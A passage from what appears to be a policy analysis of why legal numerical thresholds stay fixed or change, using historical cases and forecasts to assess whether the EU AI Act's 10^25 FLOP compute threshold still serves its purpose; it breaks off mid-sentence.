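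Focal points also make small corrections difficult. An official who proposes 2.7 × 10^25 has to explain why the number shouldn't be 2.5 × 10^25 or 3 × 10^25. Schelling's phrase for the argument defending an arbitrary stopping place is "If not here, where?", and that argument works against every alternative that isn't a round number. The next obvious threshold above 10^25 is 10^26, a tenfold increase that would release many companies from the rules at once and so attract much more opposition.

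*Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (2000) argues that a legal rule may guide behaviour even without the threat of punishment, by giving people with a common interest something to coordinate around. Two drivers who meet at a junction both want to avoid a crash, so a rule about who goes first helps them even if no police officer is nearby. A customer and a supplier who need a definition of an "advanced" AI model could use a legal number for the same reason, even if neither thinks it is a good one.

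#### Money already spent

Companies defend old rules because their earlier investments in complying with them keep producing benefits, while an alternative would need new investments. People often attribute this to sunk costs. Economists would object that costs nobody can recover should make no difference to what a company does next, and Pierson agrees that the term is unfortunate.

Suppose a company's reporting system costs €3 million a year to run, and a replacement would cost €2 million a year plus €4 million to set up. Over three years, the company should keep the old system, because that costs €9 million and switching costs €10 million. Over five years, it should switch, because keeping the old system costs €15 million and switching costs €14 million. The decision depends on these future costs, not on what the company originally paid for the old system.

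For a compute threshold, these costs depend on the direction of the change. Lowering the number brings in new companies, which must pay to set up evaluations, security and incident reporting. Raising it mostly lets companies stop paying for these. Compliance costs are therefore a real obstacle to lowering the threshold but only a weak one to raising it. A provider that has already built its safety team may still dislike a higher threshold for competitive reasons, because rivals would avoid the same expense.

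#### People who gain from the line

Coate and Morris (1995), in *Policy Persistence*, argue that a policy can create its own defenders. Beneficiaries take actions that make the policy worth more to them, and they will then pay more to keep it. For example, a farmer with a subsidy for one crop buys machinery that is useless for any other. After five years, losing the subsidy would hurt the farmer much more than never having had it, so the farmer lobbies harder to keep it. Coate and Morris show that the result can be a political failure in the strict sense that another sequence of policies would have left some people better off and nobody worse off.

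Companies just below a compute threshold are its obvious beneficiaries. A developer might plan its products, budget and hiring around staying there, and would then lose more from a lower threshold than it would have at the start. Consultants and testing firms that serve companies above the threshold would lose clients if it rose. If both groups defend their interests, the threshold may stay where it is even if nobody thinks it is right.

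#### Doing nothing

The simplest reason is that a number in force stays in force until somebody acts. Pierson argues that this matters more in politics than in business. A company with a bad product loses customers to a better one, but people can't switch to a rival regulator when an agency's rule is outdated. It is also hard to measure how well a rule works, and the disadvantages of changing it come early, while the benefits often arrive when somebody else is in office. In 1981 David Stockman, the US budget director, refused to spend political capital on a pension shortfall expected in 2010, calling it "some other guy's problem".

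Pierson adds that the people who design institutions often make them hard to change on purpose, to bind opponents who may later win power or to make their own promises credible. The AI Act mostly does the reverse with 10^25 by letting the Commission amend it, so this argument explains the persistence of constitutions better than that of an adjustable number. The short horizons and difficulty of measurement he describes still apply strongly to the Commission.

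### Persistence is not proof of a mistake

It would be easy to conclude from all this that old rules are usually bad rules. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, show why that would be wrong. They separate three claims that people tend to run together:

- An early choice had lasting effects, but the outcome is as good as any other. Someone who parts their hair on the left for life because of a whim loses nothing by it.
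- The choice turned out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time, and changing now would cost more than it is worth.
- A better option was feasible, people had the information to recognise it, and they still failed to take it.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three kinds of path dependence, and only the third is an avoidable error. Their example is the contest between VHS and Beta videotapes. If the formats were equally good, the victory of VHS was arbitrary and harmless. If Beta later proved better in ways that early buyers couldn't foresee, the result was regrettable but not inefficient, given what they knew. To show an avoidable error, a critic would have to show that buyers could have known Beta was better and had a workable way to choose it together, or that switching now would be worth the cost. Liebowitz and Margolis think writers on path dependence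 often give evidence for one of the first two kinds and then conclude that they have found the third.

Pierson replied that a social scientist may want to explain an outcome even if nobody could have prevented it. He also argued that the critics' confidence that mistakes get corrected depends on markets. An investor can profit by backing a better technology early, but nobody can patent a better regulation and collect the savings. Both replies are sound, but anyone who calls a legal number obsolete still has to name a feasible alternative and show that it is worth the money and effort of switching.

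The negotiators had a reasonable case in 2023 for a threshold on the order of 10^25, so any avoidable error is more likely to be in how the Commission has used its power to amend the number.

### When waiting is rational

Some delay is sensible even for a perfectly diligent regulator. A restaurant that reprinted its menu whenever the cost of onions changed would waste money, so it leaves its prices alone for a while and then corrects them all at once. Economists call the cost of changing a price a menu cost. Zhao and Kling (2000), in *Policy Persistence in Environmental Regulation*, apply related reasoning to pollution standards. They find that when changing policy is costly and the damage from pollution is uncertain, forward-looking officials should often avoid changes or make smaller ones.

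A simple model gives the best interval between revisions. Suppose each revision sets the threshold exactly right, but the threshold then fits less well as time passes. The yearly harm from the misfit starts at zero after each revision and rises by c units every year. This harm might be pointless paperwork for ordinary models or missing safeguards for dangerous ones. Each revision also imposes a burden of K units through studies, consultation, political effort and adjustment by companies.

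If the regulator revises every T years, the harm between revisions adds up to c × T² / 2. Adding K and dividing by T gives the average cost per year:

average cost = c × T / 2 + K / T

The first term grows with the wait and the second shrinks. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2K / c)

The numbers in this table are invented for illustration. The harm grows by 4 units a year, and a revision costs either 8 or 32 units.

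| Years between revisions | Average yearly cost if a revision costs 8 | Average yearly cost if a revision costs 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 34.0 |
| 2 | **8.0** | 20.0 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 10.0 | **16.0** |
| 6 | 13.3 | 17.3 |

At the lower revision cost, the regulator should update the threshold every two years. If a revision costs four times as much, the best interval is four years. In both cases the threshold is out of date for nearly the whole period even though the regulator is behaving correctly, so a visibly outdated threshold is not enough to show neglect.

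The speed of change matters as much as the cost of revision. If the harm grew steadily but four times as fast, the best wait would halve. If the harm instead rose with the square of the elapsed time, because a badly outdated threshold does disproportionate damage, quadrupling the cost of revision would lengthen the wait by only about 60%. On either assumption, a number about AI should be revised more often than one about something that changes slowly, such as the width of roads.

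The model also shows how a sensible wait can turn into entrenchment. It assumes that the regulator counts all the harm, but an agency bears most of the cost of a revision, while other people bear most of the misfit. If a revision costs 8 units and the agency gives the public's harm a quarter of its true weight, it will wait four years instead of two, and the average yearly cost to everyone together will be 10 units instead of 8. Lobbying can also lengthen the wait by raising K, the cost of a revision, since an agency that expects a fight over every revision will make fewer of them.

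Uncertainty about the direction of change is harder to fit into the formula. A regulator that hasn't decided whether to track the leading models or a fixed level of capability risks revising the threshold and then having to reverse the revision. Zhao and Kling's result suggests moving in smaller steps in such cases, but officials who prefer round numbers will tend to move by a whole power of ten. Together, these could keep the threshold unchanged for a long time and then lead to a very large change.

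### Where the comparison with period labels fails

Historians use period labels to describe the past, and one who ignores a label such as 1492 may get a bad review but won't be fined. Their use of a label is therefore at least some evidence that they find it useful. Companies' compliance with the 10^25 threshold is not evidence that they find it useful, because the law requires them to comply and they may be fined if they don't.

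Unlike a period label such as "the Middle Ages", a legal threshold can also change the behaviour of the people it applies to. A developer can stop a training run at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the threshold, or distil a large model into a smaller one to keep the officially counted compute down. If many developers did this, more models would sit just below the threshold, and it would become a worse guide to capability. A regulator looking only at the compute figures might then mistake the gap above the threshold for a natural boundary between two kinds of model.

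The most important difference from period labels is that a legal authority can change the threshold, and the old number then loses its force on a set date. If historians all agreed tomorrow that the Middle Ages ended in 1750, schools would still need decades to catch up. Pierson concedes that governments can sometimes move a whole society from one path to another, and gives the example of Britain's shift to metric units. The main problem there was getting everyone to change at the same time, which a law does well. He doubts that governments will often succeed when switching is expensive.

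No one in particular is to blame if "the Middle Ages" is a poor name, but the Commission can change the 10^25 threshold. If that threshold is a poor one, people can ask the Commission why it hasn't changed it, and the Commission may have a good reason.

### Five tests

Five questions capture the useful part of the comparison. A single "yes" proves little, since many good rules would also get one. A legal number resembles an outdated period label to the extent that all five answers are "yes".

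1. Was the exact cut conventional? It was if neighbouring values would have been equally defensible at the time. This is true of 1492, and the drafting history suggests that it is true of 10^25.
2. Has its reason lapsed? The original purpose has to be compared with what the line now picks out. If a number had two purposes, it may have failed at one and still serve the other.
3. Do people use it regardless? Legally required use counts for little here. Better evidence would be officials who rely on the number when the law gives them other ways to decide, or people who adopt it voluntarily without asking whether it still fits.
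4. Do other things now depend on it? *Path Dependence and Legal Development* calls a legal approach "embedded" according to how many other parts of the law rely on it. For a threshold, the relevant rules and contracts are those that rely on the value itself, since those that only need some measure of compute would survive a new number.
5. Is it costly to move? The kind of cost matters as much as the amount. Time spent studying models to find a better number is a good reason to wait. Resistance from companies that have arranged their business around the old one is a sign of entrenchment.

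## What has happened to other numerical cutoffs in law?

Seven cases from the United States and Europe help explain why some numbers in law have stayed the same for half a century while officials revise others every year. Nobody has changed the US rule on reporting cash transactions above $10,000, the EU's 3% limit on government deficits, or the 50-employee mark at which French companies take on extra duties. American authorities have changed the limits on exporting fast computers, the size at which banks face stricter supervision, and the value at which companies must report a merger. The EU's threshold of 45 million users for very large online platforms comes with a formula for adjusting it, but the formula has not yet changed the number.

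### Ten thousand dollars in cash

American banks, casinos and money transmitters must file a report when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000 in a day. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required these reports so that investigators could follow criminal money, but it didn't name an amount. The Treasury chose $10,000 in a regulation finalised in 1972, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Why Do 1970s Prices Dictate Anti-Money Laundering Rules?* notes that this was more than a typical American household earned in a year at the time.

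The 2023 equivalent of the $10,000 threshold was about $72,880. If prices have risen by about 3% a year since, the figure for 2026 is close to $80,000. The Treasury has not changed the number, but the rule has become much stricter because $10,000 now buys less than a seventh of what it did. The threshold was for extraordinary sums, but it now covers ordinary ones, such as the price of a used car or a grocery shop's weekly takings.

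Financial institutions filed 20.9 million of these reports in fiscal year 2023, about 62% more than in 2002. The GAO calculated that a threshold adjusted for inflation would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014, and that doubling it to $20,000 would have removed 65% of those filed in 2023. In 2023, law enforcement agencies opened less than 3% of the reports filed over the previous ten years.

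The people who use the reports don't think this number has outlived its reason, although it appears to have. In the GAO's survey of law enforcement agencies, an estimated 76% thought that a higher threshold would hurt their ability to fight crime. Of the agencies that named an ideal threshold, about two-thirds chose one below $10,000. Investigators at the Department of Homeland Security also worried that a new figure would make it harder to prove that a suspect knew where the threshold was. Presumably everybody in the business knows the current one, because it has stayed the same for fifty years.

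Some evidence supports the police. Investigators opened 3.4% of the reports on transactions above $50,000 and 2.2% of those below, a small enough difference to suggest that smaller transactions interest them too. The reports have become a database to search for names and account numbers, so more entries make it more useful. But banks have also had to report suspicious transactions since the 1990s, so the police would still learn about some smaller sums if the threshold rose.

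Nobody knows how much the outdated threshold costs. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which runs the system, estimated that a report takes eight minutes to file, and the GAO used FinCEN's figures to calculate a cost of about $3.40 per report. Some banks and credit unions put it at between $10 and $81. For 20.9 million reports a year, the total is $71 million on FinCEN's figures and $1.7 billion at the top of the banks' range. An official using the menu-cost model to calculate the best time to revise the threshold would have a cost estimate that is uncertain by a factor of more than twenty.

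The Treasury could have changed the threshold at any time by issuing a new regulation. FinCEN studied the question in 2004 and asked users of the reports about it in 2019, and neither effort led to a change. Congress then ordered a review, due in January 2022. The Treasury had not delivered it by July 2024, and officials blamed competing priorities.

Pressure to raise the threshold has grown since. In January 2026 a House committee approved a bill to raise it to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years, according to Rep. Barry Loudermilk's office in *Rep. Loudermilk on Committee Advancing Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (2026). The vote was 30 to 24, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy. In July, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (Roland, 2026) reported that FinCEN's director said senior Treasury officials might raise the figure,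 although the agency had left it out of a related rule proposal. In September the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the department was considering higher thresholds that reflect how long a bank has known its customer, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026).

FinCEN has been much quicker to lower a reporting threshold than to raise one. In 2025 it ordered certain money services businesses near the Mexican border to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. That order replaced one with a $200 threshold, according to PolicyRisk's *Border Bucks Beware*. The $1,000 rule still covered some businesses in Texas and New Mexico in September 2026, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026). The agency can evidently set a new number, at least for a limited area, when it sees an urgent reason,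 but it has not treated five decades of inflation as such a reason.

### Three per cent of GDP

EU governments are supposed to keep their annual budget deficits within 3% of gross domestic product (GDP). The number seems to come from France, where François Mitterrand's new government wanted a simple rule in 1981 for turning down ministers who asked for more money. Guy Abeille, a budget official, helped to supply one. "We dreamt up this figure of 3% in less than an hour," he later told *Le Parisien*, as translated in CounterPunch's *How Europe’s Budget Straightjacket was Born* (2014). He added that there was no theory behind it. This is one participant's memory of events three decades earlier, and it explains the French rule better than why eleven other governments accepted the same figure.

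European governments adopted the deficit limit of 3% of GDP in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set the conditions for joining the euro. They also set a value of 60% of GDP for government debt. The economists Buti and Gaspar (2021), in *Maastricht values*, recall that the negotiators agreed on the debt figure first, and that it was close to the average of the twelve countries then. They say that neither number has a solid basis in theory or evidence, and that nobody claimed otherwise.

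The two numbers do fit together arithmetically. A deficit adds to a country's debt, while growth in the economy makes the existing debt smaller as a share of GDP. Approximately:

change in debt ratio = deficit − growth × debt ratio

Growth here is nominal, so it includes inflation. Around 1990, a reasonable forecast was 3% real growth plus 2% inflation, or 5% in total. With debt at 60% of GDP and a deficit of 3% of GDP, the change in the debt ratio is 3 − (0.05 × 60) = 0, so debt stays at 60% of GDP.

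Nominal growth in these twelve countries has more recently been around 3%. At that rate, a deficit of 3% of GDP raises debt from 60% of GDP by 3 − (0.03 × 60) = 1.2% of GDP in the first year. Debt then keeps rising, ever more slowly, towards 100%.

| Nominal growth | Deficit that keeps debt at 60% of GDP | Debt level that a 3% deficit leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 60% |
| 4% | 2.4% | 75% |
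| 3% | 1.8% | 100% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 150% |

If the deficit limit was meant to hold debt at 60% of GDP, it should have fallen to 1.8% at 3% growth. But average debt in the twelve countries is now around 100% of GDP, and at that growth rate a 3% deficit would hold it there. Some economists have therefore proposed raising the debt value to 100% and keeping the deficit limit. The 3% limit now has a second justification that nobody had in mind in 1992. This is a reason to doubt the arithmetic as a defence of 3% in particular, because almost any deficit limit can be made to look consistent if the debt target can be chosen freely.

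The number also became stricter in law than its drafters intended. The *Protocol on the EDP annexed to the Treaty establishing the European Community* calls both figures "reference values". Buti and Gaspar explain that the Commission was meant to use them to look for "gross errors" of policy, with some room for judgement. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 turned 3% into a hard ceiling.

Buti and Gaspar cite work at the International Monetary Fund by Francesca Caselli and Philippe Wingender, who found that the Maastricht limit of 3% on deficits drew government budgets towards it. Large deficits and large surpluses both became rarer after Maastricht. The limit restrained the countries that borrowed most, but it may have led more careful ones to think that any deficit below 3% was fine.

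Priewe (2020), in *Why 60 and 3 Percent*, called for a thorough rethink of the EU's fiscal rules because the relationship between interest rates and growth had changed so much. The EU rewrote the rules in April 2024, but the Council of the EU's *Economic governance framework* still lists 3% as the reference value for deficits. Governments could replace the protocol that sets this figure without a full treaty revision, but only by unanimous vote. Those that want a looser limit and those that want a tighter one can therefore block each other's changes, and when they do, the limit stays at 3%.

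### Forty-nine employees

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees. The number dates from a 1946 law that required companies with 50 employees, rather than 100, to have a works council, which management must inform and consult. Lawmakers wanted to give workers a say in larger companies while sparing small ones the expense. Later laws attached more duties to the same number. For example, a company with 50 employees must draw up a formal plan before mass redundancies, and since 1990 it has had to share profits with its staff, a duty that previously began at 100 employees. Each added duty made the threshold harder to move, because changing it would have meant revising several laws at once.

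Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen measured the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), using records of French companies from 1995 to 2007. The number of companies normally falls smoothly as size increases, so there should be slightly fewer with 50 employees than with 49. France had more than twice as many companies with 49 employees as with 50, a pile-up that economists call bunching.

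The three economists estimated the cost of the rules from the excess of companies at 49 employees and the shortage at larger sizes. In their model, more able managers run larger companies, and each manager compares the profit from hiring more people with the cost of the extra duties. A manager who would otherwise have employed 52 people may do better to stop at 49, while one who would have employed 500 will accept the duties but hire somewhat fewer people. They found that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

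They estimated the total loss at 3.4% of GDP, which is large for a rule about works councils and paperwork. Much of that figure depends on the assumption that French wages do not adjust easily. When companies hire less, wages can fall until other companies take on the spare workers, but if wages don't fall enough, some people end up unemployed. With fully flexible wages, the estimated loss would have been 1.3%. In the model, workers lose the most, and small companies gain because labour becomes cheaper for them.

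Some of the bunching may also reflect false reporting. Philippe Askenazy, Thomas Breda and colleagues compared different official records in 2022 and found signs that companies near the threshold had under-reported their workforce. A company that claims 49 employees when it has 53 is breaking the law, but it hasn't given up any growth. To the extent that companies did this, the threshold did less economic damage than the bunching suggests, and enforcement is a bigger problem.

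France reformed the system in the PACTE law of 2019. The law kept the threshold of 50 employees and raised the threshold for some other duties from 20 to 50. But most of the duties it covered now begin only after a company has been at or above the threshold for five calendar years in a row, and a single year below restarts the count. The body that replaced the works council follows a separate twelve-month rule. A company can therefore hire a fiftieth employee without facing most of the consequences immediately, so the cost that Garicano and colleagues measured is probably lower today.

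The US Treasury faced the same behaviour among bank customers, some of whom split a large deposit into several smaller ones to avoid a report on their cash. Splitting deposits for this purpose is a federal crime, and banks filed over 500,000 reports on suspected cases in 2023, the GAO found. Since 1987 the Treasury has required banks to add together related transactions on the same day, which makes avoidance harder but also makes compliance more complicated. Some banks now record who is making a deposit of only $500, in case that person deposits more before closing time.

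### Computers too fast to export

The closest precedent for the EU threshold is an American limit on computer exports. During and after the Cold War, the US government restricted exports of powerful computers because other countries could use them to design nuclear weapons or break codes. It rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The EU threshold counts total operations rather than speed, but in both cases regulators used computing power as a stand-in for what somebody might do with it.

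The limits rose quickly from the start. In 1994 the government raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 MTOPS to 1,500. Two years later the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. The third tier was a group of about fifty countries that included China, India and Russia. Exporters could sell computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there without a licence, but only up to 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, and they had to judge for themselves whether a buyer was civilian or military. In 1997 it emerged that an American company had sold machines to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

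Congress responded in the defence authorisation act it passed that November, which required exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a third-tier country. Officials then had ten days to object. The president could raise the threshold, but only after sending Congress a report justifying the change and waiting 180 days.

The limit was out of date almost at once. In 1999 Apple advertised its Power Mac G4, a desktop computer for ordinary customers, with pictures of tanks and the boast that the government had classified it as a weapon. Presidents Clinton and Bush then raised the notification level again and again:

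| When the level took effect | MTOPS |
|---|---|
| Early 1998 | 2,000 |
| January 2000 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 12,500 |
| Early 2001 | 28,000, and soon afterwards 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 95-fold in about four years, doubling every seven or eight months on average, much faster than the chips themselves improved. Part of the increase corrected a figure that had been too low when Congress chose it. Manufacturers were also combining more processors in a single machine. But the increase is hard to explain by technical progress alone, and the government was in effect giving up on controlling most of these exports. Congress's auditors complained that the presidents' reports gave a lot of information about which computers were widely available but little about what a foreign military could do with them.

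The 180-day waiting period made the problem worse. If computer performance doubles every eighteen months, it rises by about 26% in that time, so a limit that was right on the day of the president's report would have been too low when it took effect. Congress had meant the wait to slow down a president who was too generous to exporters, but it also delayed every sensible correction. Congress shortened it to 60 days in late 2000.

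Raising the limit couldn't fix the flaw in rating each machine separately. By the late 1990s, engineers were linking ordinary computers into clusters that did the work of a supercomputer. A buyer could import a few hundred machines, each well below the limit, and connect them, so the rating of each machine was a very poor guide to the computing power the buyer would end up with.

In April 2006 the Commerce Department replaced MTOPS with a measure called adjusted peak performance. It adds up the floating-point operations per second of a computer's processors and gives each type of processor a weight:

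adjusted peak performance = sum of (weight × operations per second)

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, specialised chips common in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for ordinary ones. The new limit was 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second. A computer built from ordinary processors could therefore reach 2.5 trillion actual operations per second before its maker needed a licence, compared with about 0.83 trillion for one built from vector processors. The weights refocused the rule on machines that customers could not easily assemble from shop-bought parts. The department has since raised this limit several times too.

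### Fifty billion dollars in assets

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted closer supervision of any bank whose failure might endanger the financial system. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 applied stricter standards, including annual stress tests, to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. The cutoff was not adjusted for inflation.

Mid-sized banks complained that they were bearing the costs of rules meant for much larger banks. Even Barney Frank, one of the two lawmakers the act is named after, came to think the figure was too low. In May 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion. Banks below $100 billion immediately left the stricter regime, and the Federal Reserve could decide which standards to keep for those in between.

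Congress raised the threshold because it had changed its mind about which banks were dangerous. Inflation doesn't explain the increase, since $50 billion in 2010 was equivalent to about $58 billion in 2018. People who argue for "updating" a legal number often want a policy change like this one, so it helps to ask how much of the proposed update reflects new circumstances and how much reflects a different policy.

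Five years later, in March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, collapsed after its depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. In 2015, when the bank was approaching $50 billion in assets, its chief executive had asked Congress to raise the threshold, and the bank was among those that benefited in 2018. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, concluded that the lighter rules had made supervision weaker and slower.

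The bank might still have failed under the old threshold. It collapsed after its bonds lost value when interest rates rose, and it might have passed the Federal Reserve's stress tests, because their main scenarios in those years mostly involved a recession with falling rates. The bank had also tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, so the problem was partly that the tougher standards still in place took effect too slowly for a bank growing that fast. Still, the old threshold would have had supervisors watching it more closely for longer, and the episode is a warning that the people who most want to raise a threshold may be the ones it was meant to cover.

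### Numbers with a formula

In 1976 Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which makes companies report large mergers to the government and wait before completing them. Regulators had found it very difficult to separate two companies that had already combined their factories and staff. The basic threshold was a deal worth $15 million, and it stayed there for 24 years until Congress raised it to $50 million in late 2000, roughly in line with inflation.

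Congress also made later changes automatic. Since 2005, the Federal Trade Commission has had to adjust the threshold each year in line with gross national product, a measure of the size of the economy. The first adjustment brought it to $53.1 million, and the figure for 2026 is $133.9 million. The formula can also lower the threshold without anyone having to campaign for it. The threshold fell slightly in 2010, after the financial crisis, and again in 2021, after the first year of the pandemic.

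Adjusting a threshold automatically preserves any mistakes in the original number. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) found that when the threshold for reporting mergers to US regulators rose to $50 million, investigations of the newly exempt deals almost stopped, and mergers between direct competitors became more common among them. A $40 million deal can still give one company control of a local market. Since 2005 the threshold has been adjusted in proportion to the American economy, but the size of the economy has little to do with how much such a deal harms customers.

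The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, uses a formula tied more directly to the rule's purpose. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The drafters wanted to cover services that reach a large part of the public, and chose 10% of the EU population, which was about 447 million in 2020. If the population rises or falls by at least 5%, the Commission must adopt a delegated act that resets the threshold to 10% of the new figure, rounded to whole millions.

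A 5% change in the EU's population would be about 22 million people. The population was around 450 million in 2025, less than 1% above its 2020 level, so the Commission has had no reason to act. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, expects the population to peak soon and then decline slowly, so the first adjustment may be decades away and will probably be downward. Like the 3% deficit limit, the 45 million threshold has not changed, but this is not a sign of neglect, because the threshold still covers the services it was meant to cover.

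Disputes are now about which users to count, which a formula for updating the threshold does not settle. The fashion retailer Zalando told the Commission that it had about 83 million monthly users, but argued that only those who saw goods from outside sellers should count, which would have put it below the threshold. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025, largely because Zalando could not show which users had seen those goods.

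### Comparing the seven

| Number | Who can change it | What triggers a change | Who gains from delay | How fast the measured quantity moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 in cash | The Treasury, by regulation, or Congress | Nothing automatic | Law enforcement, which gets more reports as prices rise | Prices have risen about 4% a year since 1972 |
| 3% deficit | EU governments, unanimously | Nothing automatic | Governments that fear a worse number for themselves | Nominal growth fell from about 5% to 3% over three decades |
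| 50 employees in France | Parliament, for the main duties | Nothing automatic | Unions, and small companies that would face new duties under a lower figure | Typical company size changes very little |
| Computer exports | The president, after a report to Congress and a wait | Nothing automatic, but constant pressure from manufacturers | Foreign competitors, and officials who favour tight controls | Speed doubled roughly every 18 to 24 months |
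| $50 billion in bank assets | Congress | Nothing automatic | The largest banks, whose smaller rivals carry extra costs | Bank assets grow by a few per cent a year |
| Merger notification | The Federal Trade Commission, by formula | The annual change in gross national product | Hardly anyone, since a delay lasts a year at most | About 4.5% a year |
| 45 million users | The Commission, which must follow a formula | A 5% change in EU population | Hardly anyone so far | Well under 1% a year |

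The legal difficulty of changing a number only partly explains whether it gets changed. The Treasury can change the cash threshold without a vote but has left it alone for more than fifty years, while changing the bank threshold required an act of Congress, which passed one after eight years. Whoever has the power to change a number must also want to use it, and inflation has made the unchanged cash threshold steadily more convenient for the police.

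Organised groups that lose money from a threshold can help get it changed, but they don't always succeed. Computer makers and mid-sized banks both lost money from old thresholds and got new ones. Banks have objected to the cash threshold for years, with as much money behind them, but have so far won no change because police forces and prosecutors oppose them and have a serious argument. Security officials had a much weaker argument for the old computer threshold, because it covered machines sold in ordinary shops.

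When officials or legislators chose a new number, they usually loosened the rule in large steps. The bank threshold rose fivefold in a day, and one of the computer limits tripled within weeks. The merger formula, by contrast, has produced small changes, two of them downward. FinCEN's border orders on cash are an exception because they tightened the rule, though only for some businesses and for limited periods.

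Seven cases can't establish how often legal numbers go out of date. Writers on regulation know these examples because something interesting happened to them, and a threshold that worked without incident for forty years would probably not have made the list. Four of the seven are American. The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The computer limits moved more often than the cash threshold, but they also measured something that changed faster, affected a different industry and had Congress watching them. The cases do show that legal numbers don't always stay fixed, and that giving an agency the power to change one doesn't guarantee it will stay current.

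None of the quantities in the table grew as fast as the largest AI training runs were growing when the EU chose its threshold. Computer speed, the fastest-growing, increased by roughly half each year, while the largest training runs were quadrupling annually. At that rate, the largest runs would double in the 180 days that Congress made presidents wait.

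## Does 10^25 still do what it was set to do?

Three years after the negotiators chose it, the threshold of 10^25 FLOP still seems to cover nearly all leading models. But it also covers many that have fallen far behind, and developers can now match a leading 2023 model with a small fraction of that compute.

### How many models are above the threshold?

When the negotiators finished, Hacker could name only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two others above the threshold. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, lists 33 models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. The list stops in mid-2025, so the count is already out of date.

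Nine of the 33 estimates are fairly precise, because the developers revealed enough about the model, its training data or its hardware. For several others, Epoch estimated compute from test results, assuming that models with similar scores were trained with similar amounts of compute. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24, and so wrongly put it above the threshold.

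Epoch labels another ten entries speculative, and eight of those have no figure. It also found 22 models that are probably below 10^25 but might not be. Depending on how many of these models are above the threshold, the count for mid-2025 could be anywhere from 23 to 55.

The 33 models come from only twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. The others include a model from the Saudi oil company Aramco and two from Mistral, which Hacker had expected to have only the basic duties. Epoch puts Mistral Large at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and its successor at 2.1 × 10^25. The list covers the whole world, so probably fewer than 33 models have duties under EU law.

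Models above 10^25 FLOP now differ enormously in ability. GPT-4o scores 127 on Anthropic's internal index, which combines many tests, while Anthropic's own Claude Fable 5.2 scores 179.4, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of figures Anthropic released in December. Epoch estimates that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Anthropic tested its own models under more favourable settings, but that is unlikely to explain a 52-point gap. The law nevertheless presumes that any model above 10^25 matches or exceeds the most advanced ones.

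#### Forecasts

The number of models above the threshold will keep rising as long as the threshold stays fixed and training runs keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) concentrates on the next power of ten, 10^26. Its forecast starts with the largest training run each year, which depends on how much companies invest, how much computing a dollar buys and how long a run lasts. Epoch then assumes that other models will be spread out below the largest run much as they have been since 2010, and counts how many exceed a given threshold. It counts only "notable" models, such as those with record performance or heavy use, and treats later versions built on the same training run as one model. The results depend heavily on investment and on how many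 companies keep up with the leader:

| Scenario | Cost of the largest computing cluster in 2030 | Notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Notable models above 10^26 by 2030 | Models in 2030 within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $30 billion | about 10 | 61 | 3 |
| Median | $200 billion | about 30 | 235 | 11 |
| Aggressive | $1 trillion | about 80 | 528 | 56 |

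In the median scenario, 235 models would be above 10^26 by 2030, but only eleven of that year's models would be close in compute to the largest training run. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The number of models above the EU threshold had already passed that range by mid-2025, and the number above 10^26 would pass it during 2026 if the median forecast is right.

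The largest training runs have grown far beyond the threshold. Epoch estimates that Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, from December 2023, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, five times the threshold. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26. To stay at a fifth of the largest known run, the threshold would have had to rise to about 9 × 10^25 within fourteen months of the political agreement.

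If the threshold is meant to identify the leaders, it should therefore go up. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of charts updated in November, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year. At that rate, growth in the largest runs would offset a tenfold increase in the threshold in about seventeen months.

### The same ability for less compute

The case for lowering the number comes from algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a given amount of training compute buys. Developers find better designs, cleaner data and better training methods, and then need less arithmetic for the same result. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues put the results of many different tests on a common scale and estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability after t years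 is then:

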